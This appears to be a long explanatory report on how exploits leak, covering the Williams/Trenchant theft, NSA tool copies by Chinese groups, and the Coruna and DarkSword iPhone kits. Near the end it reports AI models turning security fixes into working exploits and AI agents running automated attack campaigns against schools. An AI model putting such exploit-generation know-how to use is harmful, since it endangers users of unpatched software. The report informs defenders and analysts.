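Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors asked for nine years, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Joshua Schulte, who gave the CIA's tools to WikiLeaks, received 40 years, partly for other crimes. One reason for the difference is that Williams faced no espionage charges. His lawyer described the exploits as "commercial products" that Trenchant could sell to any customer without the government's permission. If that is right, selling only to the United States and select allies was largely the company's own choice.

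The size of the loss is less certain than official statements suggest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted costing the company $35 million. That figure began as his own estimate, given to FBI agents, of what Items 1 and 3 alone were worth. Prosecutors then asked the court to make him repay that amount.

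Trenchant and L3Harris submitted sealed evidence of their losses and were due to argue their case at a closed hearing in May 2026. The court cancelled the hearing and ordered Williams to pay the two companies $10 million, as Zero Day reported. He already owed $1.3 million under his plea agreement, so the total came to $11.3 million, less than a third of what prosecutors had wanted.

Even the lower figure, the $10 million at which the court put the companies' additional loss, is far more than the $1.3 million Operation Zero paid for all eight items. A thief can sell cheaply because somebody else paid for the research, so stolen exploits may reach buyers who could never have afforded to develop them or to hire a firm like Trenchant.

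### Sanctions on the broker

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies. One of them was Oleg Kucherov, who officials believe belongs to Trickbot, a criminal gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. They accuse him of giving Zelenyuk material support. These allegations don't show that Trickbot received any of Williams's exploits.

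The Treasury, as quoted by teiss, said that besides reselling exploits, Operation Zero had tried to develop spyware and ways to extract sensitive data that people upload to AI applications. The Treasury also said it had used social media to recruit hackers and to seek business with foreign intelligence agencies.

The State Department added sanctions under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. It was the first time the government had used the law. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) that the government applied it to brokers who had acquired stolen technology but had not stolen it themselves. The two sets of sanctions block any property the targets have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them.

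These measures make it riskier for an American researcher to sell to Operation Zero, and they may deter banks and customers in other countries. They threaten the company itself less, because it is based in Russia and pays its suppliers in cryptocurrency. Zelenyuk had set up a company in Dubai in December 2024, and the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) concluded that he probably did so partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The Dubai company is now under sanctions, but a broker can register another. The sanctions came almost four years after Williams's first contract and did not recover the code.

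### The attempted sale at NSO Group

In an earlier case, prosecutors in 2018 charged a former NSO Group employee with stealing the company's source code and trying to sell it, but the sale did not go through. After Williams pleaded guilty, John Scott-Railton, a Citizen Lab researcher who studies hacking firms, cited the NSO case and called for more congressional oversight, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

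The NSO case ended while the thief was still trying to sell the code. This stage is dangerous for any insider, because he has to reveal that he has the code to prospective buyers, who may be informants or may warn the company. Williams got past it by going to a broker that was openly looking for exploits. After that, Trenchant's best chance of discovering the theft was for someone to recognise its code in someone else's possession, and by the time that happened, a foreign broker was already offering it for sale.

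The warning in October 2024 did not stop Williams either. The FBI did not confront him until ten months later, after he had delivered all eight components.

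## Copying a tool from the attacks it is used in

An agency can leak an exploit just by using it, even if its staff are honest and its archive is secure, because somebody may be recording what reaches the target. At least two Chinese groups had versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published the originals. One probably rebuilt its version from recordings of an NSA attack, and the other may have captured the files from an NSA attack too.

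### What an attack leaves behind

How much someone can copy from a recorded attack depends on the kind of exploit. EternalBlue sends messages to a Windows service over the network. Anyone monitoring that network can save the messages but not the program that produced them, so anyone copying the exploit has to work out why the messages worked and write a new program to send them. An exploit that raises the attacker's privileges usually runs as a program on a computer the attacker has already entered. Whoever captures it has working code, but not the source code or the manual. A browser exploit typically arrives as a script on a web page, and a copy of the script may work with few changes.

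Attackers take precautions against having their tools copied. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, Google Threat Analysis Group, 2024) describes several from attacks through Mongolian government websites. When an iPhone opened one of the pages, a small program identified its exact model. The server then sent either an encrypted next stage or nothing, and it released the decryption key only after a further request. In a later version aimed at Android phones, the phone and the server agreed on a key, so a recording of the traffic was no longer enough to decrypt the exploit. Other attackers use links that work only once, as in the Emirates.

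These measures make capture less likely but can't rule it out. The device has to decrypt the exploit to run it, and someone who controls the device can record it then. A check on the phone's model blocks a crude imitation but not a real phone that investigators have prepared. The attacker also has to avoid capture every time, because one capture is enough to copy the exploit. Google obtained the exploits from the Mongolian websites despite the checks and encryption.

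### Signs of how a copy was made

Outsiders rarely see an exploit change hands. They usually have to infer how it happened from only two similar programs and the dates of the attacks.

| Possible route | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Capture from an attack | Only the stages that reach a target; traces of a particular computer or connection; new code where the copier had to fill a gap |
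| Theft from the holder | Material that normally stays with the holder, such as control software, source code or exploits not used in the attack |
| Purchase | A complete exploit, perhaps with updates when a fix breaks it |
| Common supplier | The same code in the hands of several users with no other known connection |

None of these signs is conclusive. A thief may use only one of the files he took, and a captured script can look exactly like a purchased one.

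### Buckeye

Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in May 2019, describes a Chinese espionage group of that name, also known as APT3. The group had been active since at least 2009, mainly against organisations in the United States. On 31 March 2016 it attacked a target in Hong Kong using a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA *backdoor* (a program that lets an attacker return to a computer and run more code on it). An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Both attacks came more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar in April 2017.

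Buckeye installed the backdoor with an exploit tool that Symantec calls Bemstour, which used two Windows flaws that were zero-days in 2016. The first, which the NSA's EternalRomance exploit also used, let the attacker corrupt the memory of the file-sharing service. To exploit it, the attacker also needed to know the layout of the computer's memory. EternalRomance got this information through a different flaw from Bemstour, which used the second zero-day. Buckeye appears to have found that one itself.

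Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar had code for newer releases of Windows than the copy the Shadow Brokers later released, so it came from a different source, or at least a different version. The group also never used FuzzBunch, the program NSA operators used to manage DoublePulsar and related tools. A thief who had reached the agency's store of tools would probably have taken FuzzBunch too. Symantec thought Buckeye might have built its tools from captured network traffic. It considered theft from a poorly secured NSA server or a leak by a rogue insider possible, but less well supported by the evidence.

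In *UPSynergy* (2019), Lechtik and Grossman of the security company Check Point reported more direct signs of capture. Messages to the Windows file-sharing service carry identification numbers that normally differ from one connection to the next. Bemstour's code included fixed values for some of these numbers. It also contained unused fragments of messages with similar numbers, and text that looked like the names of a computer and its user. A programmer writing the tool from scratch would have had no reason to include any of this, but all of it would appear in a recording of somebody else's attack.

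Lechtik and Grossman also cite the extra zero-day as evidence that Buckeye copied the tool from an attack rather than stealing it. Windows 8 had closed the information leak that EternalRomance relied on, so the NSA made a version called EternalSynergy that used a different leak. Buckeye found its own leak, which it would not have needed if it had had EternalSynergy. This argument is weaker than the one from the leftover numbers, because a thief who had stolen only EternalRomance would have faced the same problem. Lechtik and Grossman think the most likely source was an NSA attack on a Chinese computer that Buckeye was monitoring, but they accept that they can't prove it beyond doubt. A memo by CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, lists the route as unknown.

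If they are right, Buckeye needed considerable skill to make its copy. It seems to have reused most of DoublePulsar's code unchanged, but it had to rebuild the exploit from the messages alone. This resembles distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one without having the stronger model itself. Buckeye's version, Bemstour, was simpler in some ways than the original, EternalRomance. Bemstour had to write to the target's memory three times to take control, compared with 24 for EternalRomance, but it was somewhat more likely to crash the computer.

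On 14 March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that both exploits used, almost a year after Buckeye's first known attack with it. During that time the "nobody but us" condition did not hold, and American organisations were exposed to a flaw that Buckeye, which had a record of spying on them, could already exploit.

The copy outlasted the group, at least in its known form. Buckeye's other tools disappeared in mid-2017, and the United States charged three alleged members that November. Somebody kept using Bemstour and DoublePulsar until at least September 2018. Symantec reported the second zero-day to Microsoft that month, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019. Eleven days later, somebody compiled a new version of Bemstour. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had continued in another form or had passed the tools to an associated group.

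### Jian and EpMe

In March 2017 Microsoft also fixed a flaw that let an attacker already on a Windows computer take full control of it. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, had reported the flaw after catching someone exploiting it. Microsoft attributed the attack to a Chinese group called APT31, and for almost four years the exploit was mistaken for Chinese work.

Itkin and Cohen, also of Check Point, traced the Chinese exploit's origin in *The Story of Jian* (2021). They named the exploit Jian, after a double-edged sword, and searched for other programs containing one of its unusual tables. They found two exploits in the files the Shadow Brokers had published. One of these, EpMe, used the same flaw as Jian and dated from 2013.

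Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so this alone did not prove copying. But the exploits also shared details that had nothing to do with the flaw. Both created a window named "h", gave a print job the number 5, and named a document with the same two characters, which make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. When Itkin and Cohen rebuilt the exploit with different details, it worked just as well. Two programmers are very unlikely to have made the same arbitrary choices by chance.

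The researchers looked for habits and mistakes in the code that would show who had copied whom. NSA exploits going back to 2008 had used the window name "h". Jian had special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. Those instructions make sense in the NSA's collection, where EpMe shared code with EpMo, an exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers had also started renumbering a list of Windows versions to suit their own conventions but stopped halfway, which left one number with two meanings. They had added a message about an "overflow", a type of error that the exploit didn't involve. These mistakes suggest that they were editing code they did not fully understand.

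The oldest part of Jian is dated 27 October 2014, so APT31 probably had the exploit for more than two years before Microsoft's fix. Dates inside a program are easy to falsify, but the case for copying doesn't depend on them.

The evidence that Jian is a copy of EpMe is strong, but how APT31 got EpMe is much less certain. Itkin and Cohen conclude that the group had the actual exploit files, in versions for both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows. They suggest that APT31 may have captured the files when the NSA used the exploit against a Chinese target, captured them on a third party's network where APT31 was also present, or stolen them by breaking into the NSA's own infrastructure. An attack on one computer would normally require only one version, so having both suggests either several captures or a theft from somewhere the NSA kept them together, such as a staging server. But there is no sign that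 APT31 had EpMo, which the NSA stored alongside EpMe and which remained a zero-day until May 2017. A thief with access to the whole collection would have had good reason to take EpMo too.

The copying eventually made the NSA's own exploit useless as well. After Lockheed Martin caught Jian, Microsoft's fix stopped both versions from working. An agency can reduce the risk of discovery by limiting how often it uses an exploit, but it can't control how carelessly a copier uses the same one.

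### APT29 and the surveillance vendors

Between November 2023 and July 2024, the attackers turned the websites of Mongolia's cabinet and foreign ministry into watering holes. Lecigne has moderate confidence that the attackers belonged to APT29, a group backed by the Russian government, partly because the payload matched one from a suspected APT29 campaign in 2021. The payload stole *cookies*, small files that keep a user logged in to a website, which the attackers could use to get into email and other accounts.

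The exploits closely resembled those of two surveillance vendors. In November 2023 and February 2024, the sites attacked iPhones with an exploit that Intellexa had used in September 2023. In July 2024, they attacked Chrome on Android phones through a flaw that NSO Group had exploited in May. Both flaws were zero-days when the vendors used them, but patches were available by the time of the Mongolian attacks. According to The Record, Google had never before seen APT29 use the same exploits as commercial vendors.

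APT29's iPhone attack stole only cookies, which the browser already held, so it needed just one browser exploit rather than a vendor's whole chain. Someone who captures only the first stage of an expensive chain can therefore still do a lot with it.

The iPhone exploit and Intellexa's shared a supporting framework and the code for triggering the flaw. They differed in small ways, such as what happened when an attack failed. Lecigne concluded that the two probably had the same author or provider. This fits a later finding by Google, reported by Red Hot Cyber. Google found in December 2025 that Intellexa probably bought its iPhone browser exploits from an outside supplier, because Google had seen other vendors and state-backed attackers use the same framework since 2021. It seems unlikely that they all captured it from one another.

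However, a common supplier would not necessarily have dealt with APT29 directly. A broker could have resold the exploit, perhaps cheaply once Apple had fixed the flaw. In its March 2026 report on Coruna, quoted by CyberScoop, Google wrote of "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits".

The Chrome exploit looks more like an adaptation. It triggered the flaw in much the same way as NSO Group's exploit but was otherwise built differently. NSO's version worked on Chrome 107 to 124, while the one on the Mongolian site worked only on 121 to 123. Someone who had bought or stolen the complete exploit would have had little reason to drop support for older versions, which people who don't update their browsers still run. The narrower range fits a programmer who had a captured sample, or who knew how the flaw worked and wrote much of the rest. The second exploit in the chain, which escaped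 Chrome's sandbox, resembled an older Intellexa exploit, so the attackers appear to have drawn on more than one source.

Theft remains possible in both cases. Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* suggests hacking as an explanation, and a state espionage group has the means to break into a vendor or one of its customers. Google says it doesn't know how APT29 acquired the exploits or whether either vendor knowingly sold them to Russia. To settle the question, investigators would need evidence from outside the code, such as a payment record, a vendor's logs or a witness.

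### Rebuilding an exploit from its fix

A copier can also work from the software maker's fix, without seeing an attack. The fix changes the faulty part of the program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can find the flaw and try to write an exploit for it. The result is only an n-day, and it lacks any refinements the original exploit had. But the fix is available to everyone, while few people can record an NSA attack.

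Until recently this was slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. It also mentions the 59 days between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry, but this is a poor comparison because WannaCry's creators used a leaked exploit and did not have to rebuild one from the fix.

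Their own tests show how much AI models have sped up turning a fix into an exploit. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model and not open to the public, 18 fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs scripts. It produced working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the browser's source code, so anyone can see a fix there before users receive it. For these flaws, the median delay was 19 days.

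Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, and for eight of them the model built exploits that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the computer. Each exploit cost about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model could at least crash the system with 13 of those 14.

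An attacker would need more than these exploits. The researchers tested the Firefox component outside the browser, so those exploits did not have to get past the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the computer. The attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection.

Keeping the strongest models away from the public does not prevent this use of AI. Anthropic's public models did worse in the same tests, even with their safeguards turned off. The best of them, Opus 4.8, built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. But Lee, of the research group Epoch AI, found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, before users received the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and required the victim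 to click once.

Attackers have begun to automate the whole process. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI framework built to analyse fixes and generate exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Its researchers found the framework on a server the attacker had left exposed. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the framework monitored popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without a human taking part.

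A campaign that began at the end of August suggests how much damage such automation can do. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes the campaign using findings from the security company GreyNoise. One person used several hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The first break-in came less than four hours after work began, and GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

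Buckeye needed the same reverse-engineering skill to turn recorded messages back into an exploit. AI models probably shorten that job too, though Anthropic and Epoch AI tested them only on building exploits from fixes.

Sometimes an AI agent can work out how to exploit a flaw without seeing the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, but whose agents found a way to exploit it before the fix came out. Open-source developers usually keep a newly reported flaw quiet while they prepare the fix. Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who commented that this practice no longer seems workable if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

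## Coruna: from a surveillance customer to cryptocurrency thieves

On 3 March 2026 Google published a report on Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit that three groups had used within a year. A surveillance vendor's customer was using it in February 2025, suspected Russian spies in the summer, and thieves in China by the end of the year. Later in March 2026 the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky (2026) traced Coruna's code to an earlier spying campaign against Kaspersky's own staff. Two former L3Harris employees say the company's Trenchant division developed at least part of the kit. If so, thieves have been emptying cryptocurrency wallets with a tool made for Western intelligence agencies. Nobody has publicly shown how the thieves got it.

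### Three users in one year

Google first captured parts of the kit in what it calls highly targeted operations by the vendor's customer. It did not identify the vendor, the customer or the targets, or say what the attackers took. The exploits came inside a framework written in JavaScript, which web pages use to run programs in a visitor's browser. The framework disguised its text and numbers in a simple but distinctive way, which made it easier to recognise when it appeared elsewhere.

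One exploit Google recovered used a flaw in WebKit, the part of the Safari browser that displays web pages. Apple fixed the flaw on 22 January 2024, so by February 2025 it was an n-day more than a year old. It had been a zero-day before the fix, so somebody may have been using the kit to attack people long before Google first saw it.

In the summer of 2025 Google found the same framework on many Ukrainian websites, including online shops, local services and sellers of industrial equipment. Attackers had broken into the sites and added an invisible frame that loaded the kit from another server. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the attackers hid it in a routine tool for measuring web traffic. The server attacked only selected iPhone users in a particular location. Google suspects a Russian espionage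 group that it labels UNC6353. Google collected three browser exploits before the server went offline, and it helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean up the websites. Google did not report what the group stole. According to iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), the purpose was surveillance.

The third group wanted money. At the end of 2025, Google found the kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and showed a pop-up urging visitors to come back on an iPhone. The sites attacked visitors regardless of their location.

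iVerify, a company that sells security software for phones, came across the same campaign independently. Its researcher Matthias Frielingsdorf describes how the team prepared several iPhones running iOS 15 to 17, visited an attack site and recorded what arrived. The site had no list of targets and no links that worked only once, and the researchers could infect the same phones repeatedly. A victim only had to load the page. iVerify (2026) found the kit mostly on pornography and cryptocurrency sites.

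Spencer Parker, iVerify's chief product officer, said the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. iVerify sells protection for iPhones, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but tens of thousands of victims is plausible for a campaign that used so many websites and did not limit whom they attacked.

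### How the kit worked

Coruna first checks that the visitor has a real iPhone and identifies the model and the version of iOS. It stops if the user is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often exploit. Frielingsdorf found that, in a later stage, Coruna looks for signs of Corellium, software that researchers use to simulate iPhones. It also deletes crash reports that earlier attempts may have left on the phone. These steps make it harder for defenders to notice the attack or capture the exploits.

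A phone that passes the first checks receives exploits suited to its version of iOS. Google counted 23 exploits, which fall into five kinds.

| Kind of exploit | Number | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 5 | Reading and changing the browser's memory |
| Pointer authentication bypass | 5 | A way past a check in newer Apple chips that stops attackers from diverting a program |
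| Sandbox escape | 2 | A way out of the browser's sandbox |
| Kernel | 6 | Control of the kernel (one of the six only leaks information) |
| Page protection bypass | 5 | A way past memory protections that Apple keeps in place even against a hijacked kernel |

A chain doesn't need every kind of exploit. For instance, the two sandbox escapes cover only certain versions of iOS 16, so chains for other versions reached the kernel without a separate sandbox escape.

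The five browser exploits cover every version from iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. The first works up to 15.1.1, and each later exploit begins at the version in which Apple fixed the previous one's flaw (15.2, 15.6, 16.2 and 16.6). The simplest explanation is that the developers maintained the kit for years and replaced each exploit when Apple fixed the flaw it used. Apple fixed the fifth exploit's flaw in iOS 17.3, and there is no sixth in the copies Google collected. Either the developers stopped, or whoever let the kit out lost access to their newer work.

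Some of the attack sites were still running when Google's report came out, so Kaspersky's researchers could collect the components and study how they fit together. Each package is labeled with the processor and iOS version it suits, and the phone downloads only the packages it needs. A successful kernel exploit leaves behind a way to read and write the kernel's memory. Another program, the launcher, uses that access to start the payload. Because the payload is a separate file, a new operator can replace it without changing the exploits.

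The code also has a place for exploits against older devices with 32-bit processors, but the files are missing. The developers may have dropped support for those devices, or the thieves may have received an incomplete copy.

The exploits contain extensive explanatory notes in what Google describes as native English. When the thieves put a debug version (a build that developers use to find faults) online, Google could read all the exploits, along with internal names such as "terrorbird" and "cassowary". Google also learned that the developers had probably called the kit Coruna.

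### The wallet-stealing payload

Different programmers appear to have written the payload on the fake finance sites. Its status messages are in Chinese, and Google found few of the functions it would expect in a surveillance vendor's spyware. Some of the messages include emojis, and their style made Google suspect that a language model had written them.

The payload hides inside the system process that manages the phone's power, which runs with high privileges. It decodes QR codes in stored images and searches the owner's notes for terms such as "bank account" and for the sequences of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has such a sequence can take the money. The payload can also download modules that attack particular apps. Google listed 18 of these apps, most of them well-known wallets. Frielingsdorf found further modules for WhatsApp and the phone's messaging service,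 and concluded that the thieves were still developing the software. The messaging module also let them control the phone by text message. Restarting the phone removed the infection, but visiting the site again could reinfect it.

Whoever wrote the exploits had tried hard to keep researchers from capturing them, but the thieves undid much of that work by serving the kit to everyone. Google had obtained only fragments from the first two groups, but it got all five chains from the thieves, the third group. The thieves had less to lose from exposure because Apple had already fixed the flaws, and the kit would still work on phones whose owners hadn't updated.

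### Operation Triangulation

Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws first discovered in a hacking campaign called Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky disclosed the campaign in June 2023, after it noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. The attackers had targeted dozens of employees' phones. Each attack began with an iMessage attachment, and the phone's owner didn't have to open anything, according to Kaspersky's report as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Operation Triangulation*. Kaspersky eventually identified four zero-days. Fortune (2023) reported that the attackers had gone undetected for years.

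On the day of Kaspersky's disclosure, Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the NSA of spying on iPhones in Russia with Apple's help. Apple told CyberScoop that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in its products. The NSA declined to comment, and Kaspersky did not say who it thought was responsible.

When Google published its report on Coruna, the evidence linking Coruna to Triangulation was weak. The details of the two flaws they shared had long been public, and other researchers had written their own exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code. Boris Larin, a researcher at Kaspersky, said that shared vulnerabilities "alone don't prove shared authorship".

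Kaspersky's researchers then compared the programs themselves. They counted five kernel exploits in Coruna, treating exploits that work together as one. They found that one was an updated version of the exploit from Triangulation. The other four shared code with it, and the developers had written two of those after Kaspersky exposed the campaign.

The updated exploit also checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple processors released in autumn 2023, even though the flaws it uses had already stopped working in a test version of iOS 16.5, which Apple released after Kaspersky reported them. Kaspersky's explanation is that all five exploits come from the same source code, so checks the developers added for the newer exploits were included when they rebuilt the old one.

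This is good evidence that the people who updated the kit had its source code and were still working on it after the summer of 2023. Someone who had captured the exploit from an attack, as Buckeye probably did with an NSA tool, would have had only the finished program and would have struggled to extend it so neatly. Capture could still explain how one of the later groups got Coruna, but it doesn't explain well how the kit came to exist.

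Kaspersky says it is confident that the same author created the kernel exploits in Coruna and Operation Triangulation. That doesn't show who the author is or who ran Operation Triangulation, since a developer may sell to several agencies. Kaspersky has not named a company or a government in either case.

### Who built it

On the day Google published its report, iVerify said the United States had probably built Coruna, but its confidence varied. In its press release, the company mentioned "some evidence" of a leaked US government framework. In its executive summary, it called American origin "very likely" in one place and stated it as fact in another. Rocky Cole, the company's cofounder, was more careful in a webinar that Nextgov reported on, where he called American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", the wording that best fits the evidence.

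Cole's case rested mostly on the style of the code. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes his interview with WIRED, in which he said the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled modules "publicly attributed to the US government". Cole, who had spent years around the US defence industry, also told CyberScoop that comments in the code reminded him of American programmers' insider jokes.

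The code's cost and quality suggest a well-funded developer, but many countries have those. The native English would fit a British or Canadian team equally well, and Trenchant grew out of two firms with Australian ties. Words in a program can also mislead. The thieves' payload uses "lazarus", the usual name for a North Korean hacking group, to generate its server addresses, yet Google attributes the campaign to a group operating from China.

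The resemblance to known American modules would be stronger evidence, but that depends on which modules Cole meant. If he meant Triangulation, the public attribution to the United States came from the Russian government.

TechCrunch published stronger evidence later in March 2026. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site that Trenchant had developed Coruna "at least in part", as quoted by Schneier on Security. One said that Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component", according to TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna*. Both spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to discuss their work. Google had already published the name, so knowing it doesn't prove that they had seen the kit. But both were familiar with L3Harris's iPhone hacking tools, and theirs is the only public testimony that connects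 Coruna to a particular company.

Other writers overstated the certainty of the claim. Schneier summarized the TechCrunch report as saying that Coruna is "definitely of US origin", and TechNadu stated as fact that Trenchant had engineered it. The employees attributed Coruna to Trenchant "at least in part", so somebody else may have contributed exploits or combined Trenchant's work with other code. Coruna is unlikely to be a loose assembly of unrelated parts, because Kaspersky's analysis found that the shared code extends beyond the kernel exploits to other components.

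Together, the testimony and the code analysis make Trenchant the most likely developer. They also suggest that the kernel exploit in Operation Triangulation came from the same people. That would give some support to Russia's accusation against the United States, but Trenchant sells to agencies in five countries, and any of them could have run the campaign. It would not support the accusation against Apple, because an agency with Apple's help probably would not have needed four zero-days to get into an iPhone.

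The organisations involved have said very little. Apple worked with Google on the research but did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Nextgov asked Apple and the NSA, and reported no answer from either. iVerify did not contact the NSA or US Cyber Command, because Cole expected them to say nothing. L3Harris is not known to have commented on the employees' account, and no government is known to have acknowledged building or losing the kit. This silence is weak evidence either way, because intelligence agencies and their contractors rarely discuss their tools.

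### How it changed hands

Google says it is unclear how Coruna spread. The most popular explanation is that Peter Williams sold some or all of it to Operation Zero. This is consistent with the circumstances, as Williams worked for the suspected developer, his buyer was Russian, and one of the kit's known users was probably Russian too. He was also selling code before and after December 2023, when the newest iOS version that Coruna attacks was released.

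No public document confirms this, and because details of the eight items are secret, it is unclear whether they included any of Coruna's exploits. Notes to a podcast with Frielingsdorf, published by cybersecpods, describe the connection as a "gut feeling". The technology blog Pixel Envy summarised TechCrunch's report and also noted that it remained unclear how the kit had leaked. Schneier wrote that a Trenchant employee seemed to have sold it to the Russian government, but Williams's known buyer was a private broker.

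The order of events is also weak evidence against this theory. If Operation Zero passed the kit to Russian intelligence, one might expect a Russian group to appear first, but Google first saw Coruna used by a surveillance vendor's customer. However, Google may have detected each group long after the group got the kit, and a broker could have sold it to the vendor as well.

A single supplier may instead have sold copies of Coruna to all three groups. In that case, the groups would not have passed it to one another, and the apparent sequence from the vendor's customer to the Russians to the thieves would only be the order in which Google noticed them. The framework on the Ukrainian websites was identical to the one Google had captured in February, and delivered the same exploits. Either a common supplier or a direct transfer would explain this.

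The leak may also have started with the surveillance vendor. Its customer is the earliest known user, and the vendor could have bought the exploits legitimately or from someone who had stolen them. An employee or the customer might then have passed them on. iVerify says a spyware vendor developed the exploit chain, but also says the chain resembles frameworks from groups affiliated with the US government. Both claims could be true if the vendor built its product around American exploits, but iVerify doesn't reconcile them.

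Finally, one group may have taken the kit from another, either by breaking into a server or by recording attacks. The first two groups' attacks would have been difficult to record because they targeted only selected phones. Attacks from the fake finance sites would have been easy to record, and iVerify recorded them, but by then the thieves already had the kit. The thieves also had a debug version, which is hard to explain as a recording because attackers normally send targets the finished build. This suggests that the thieves got their copy from someone with access to more than a victim's phone would receive.

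More than one of these explanations could be true. Williams could have started the leak, a broker could have supplied the vendor and the Russian group, and the thieves could have bought an old copy from someone else. A description of the eight items Williams sold might confirm or rule out his part, but it would not show how the thieves in China got the kit.

### The second-hand market

Google took Coruna's spread as evidence of a "second hand" market, where exploits are resold after their first owners have used them as zero-days, sometimes after the software's maker has fixed the flaws. The security researcher Patrick Wardle, quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that even "lowly cybercriminals" had been using zero-days to hack Apple devices. But by the time Google found the thieves, Apple had fixed the flaws, and the thieves were attacking people who had not updated.

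Such a market makes economic sense. An intelligence agency usually wants to get into a particular person's phone, and an old exploit is useless if that person has installed the latest update. A thief can make money from any visitor whose phone is still vulnerable. An exploit may therefore still be worth buying for a criminal after it has lost most of its value to a spy, and the seller has already recovered the cost of developing or acquiring it.

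The size of this market is unknown. iVerify says about half a dozen toolkits for taking over iPhones circulate on it at any time, but does not explain how it got that number. Google reported three users of Coruna, which shows that copies spread, but it did not report seeing a sale. Operation Zero's resale of some of Williams's tools is better evidence that such trading happens.

Attackers continued to use Coruna after Google's report. Roshan and Stein found exploits from the same family in malicious advertisements aimed at iPhone users as late as November 2026.

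## DarkSword: one exploit chain shared by several users, then published

On 18 March 2026, two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google described another iPhone exploit chain that several groups were using. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), attackers had used the chain in four countries since November 2025. Within a week, somebody posted a working copy on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

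Nobody has shown that a government built or lost DarkSword. Google refers only to its "developers" and doesn't name a company. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed servers, calls DarkSword a commercial chain in *What Is DarkSword?* but doesn't say who sold it. The case is still relevant to how government tools leak, because a suspected Russian espionage group and customers of a surveillance vendor had DarkSword before the public did.

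### A chain written in JavaScript

DarkSword attacks iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It has exploits for six vulnerabilities but uses only five on any one phone, because two are alternative ways into the browser for different versions of iOS. Once in the browser, it bypasses pointer authentication, a check in Apple's chips that Coruna also had to bypass. The attacker's code then moves from the part of Safari that displays web pages to the part that handles graphics, and from there into a system service that plays media. The last exploit gives the code access to the kernel's memory.

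Google classed three of the six flaws as zero-days in the attacks it saw. The other three may have been zero-days earlier. Apple did not fix the kernel flaw until iOS 18.7.2, and the developers seem to have written parts of the chain before iOS 18.7 came out in September 2025.

Every stage of DarkSword, including the payloads, is written in JavaScript. iPhones normally run machine code only if it has an approved digital signature, and Apple's memory protections enforce this rule even against an attacker who has reached the kernel. Coruna included five exploits just to bypass those protections. JavaScript avoids the problem because it is text that the JavaScript engine, a program already on the phone, reads and carries out. Once DarkSword is inside the media service, it loads another copy of the engine there and keeps running scripts. The developers had to work out how a script could call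 the phone's internal functions, which is difficult, but they didn't have to find a flaw in the memory protections.

### The first users

| User | Known attacks | iOS versions | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified group (Google's label is UNC6748) | Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Up to 18.5 at first, then 18.6 and 18.7 | GHOSTKNIFE, a backdoor that copies messages and can record sound |
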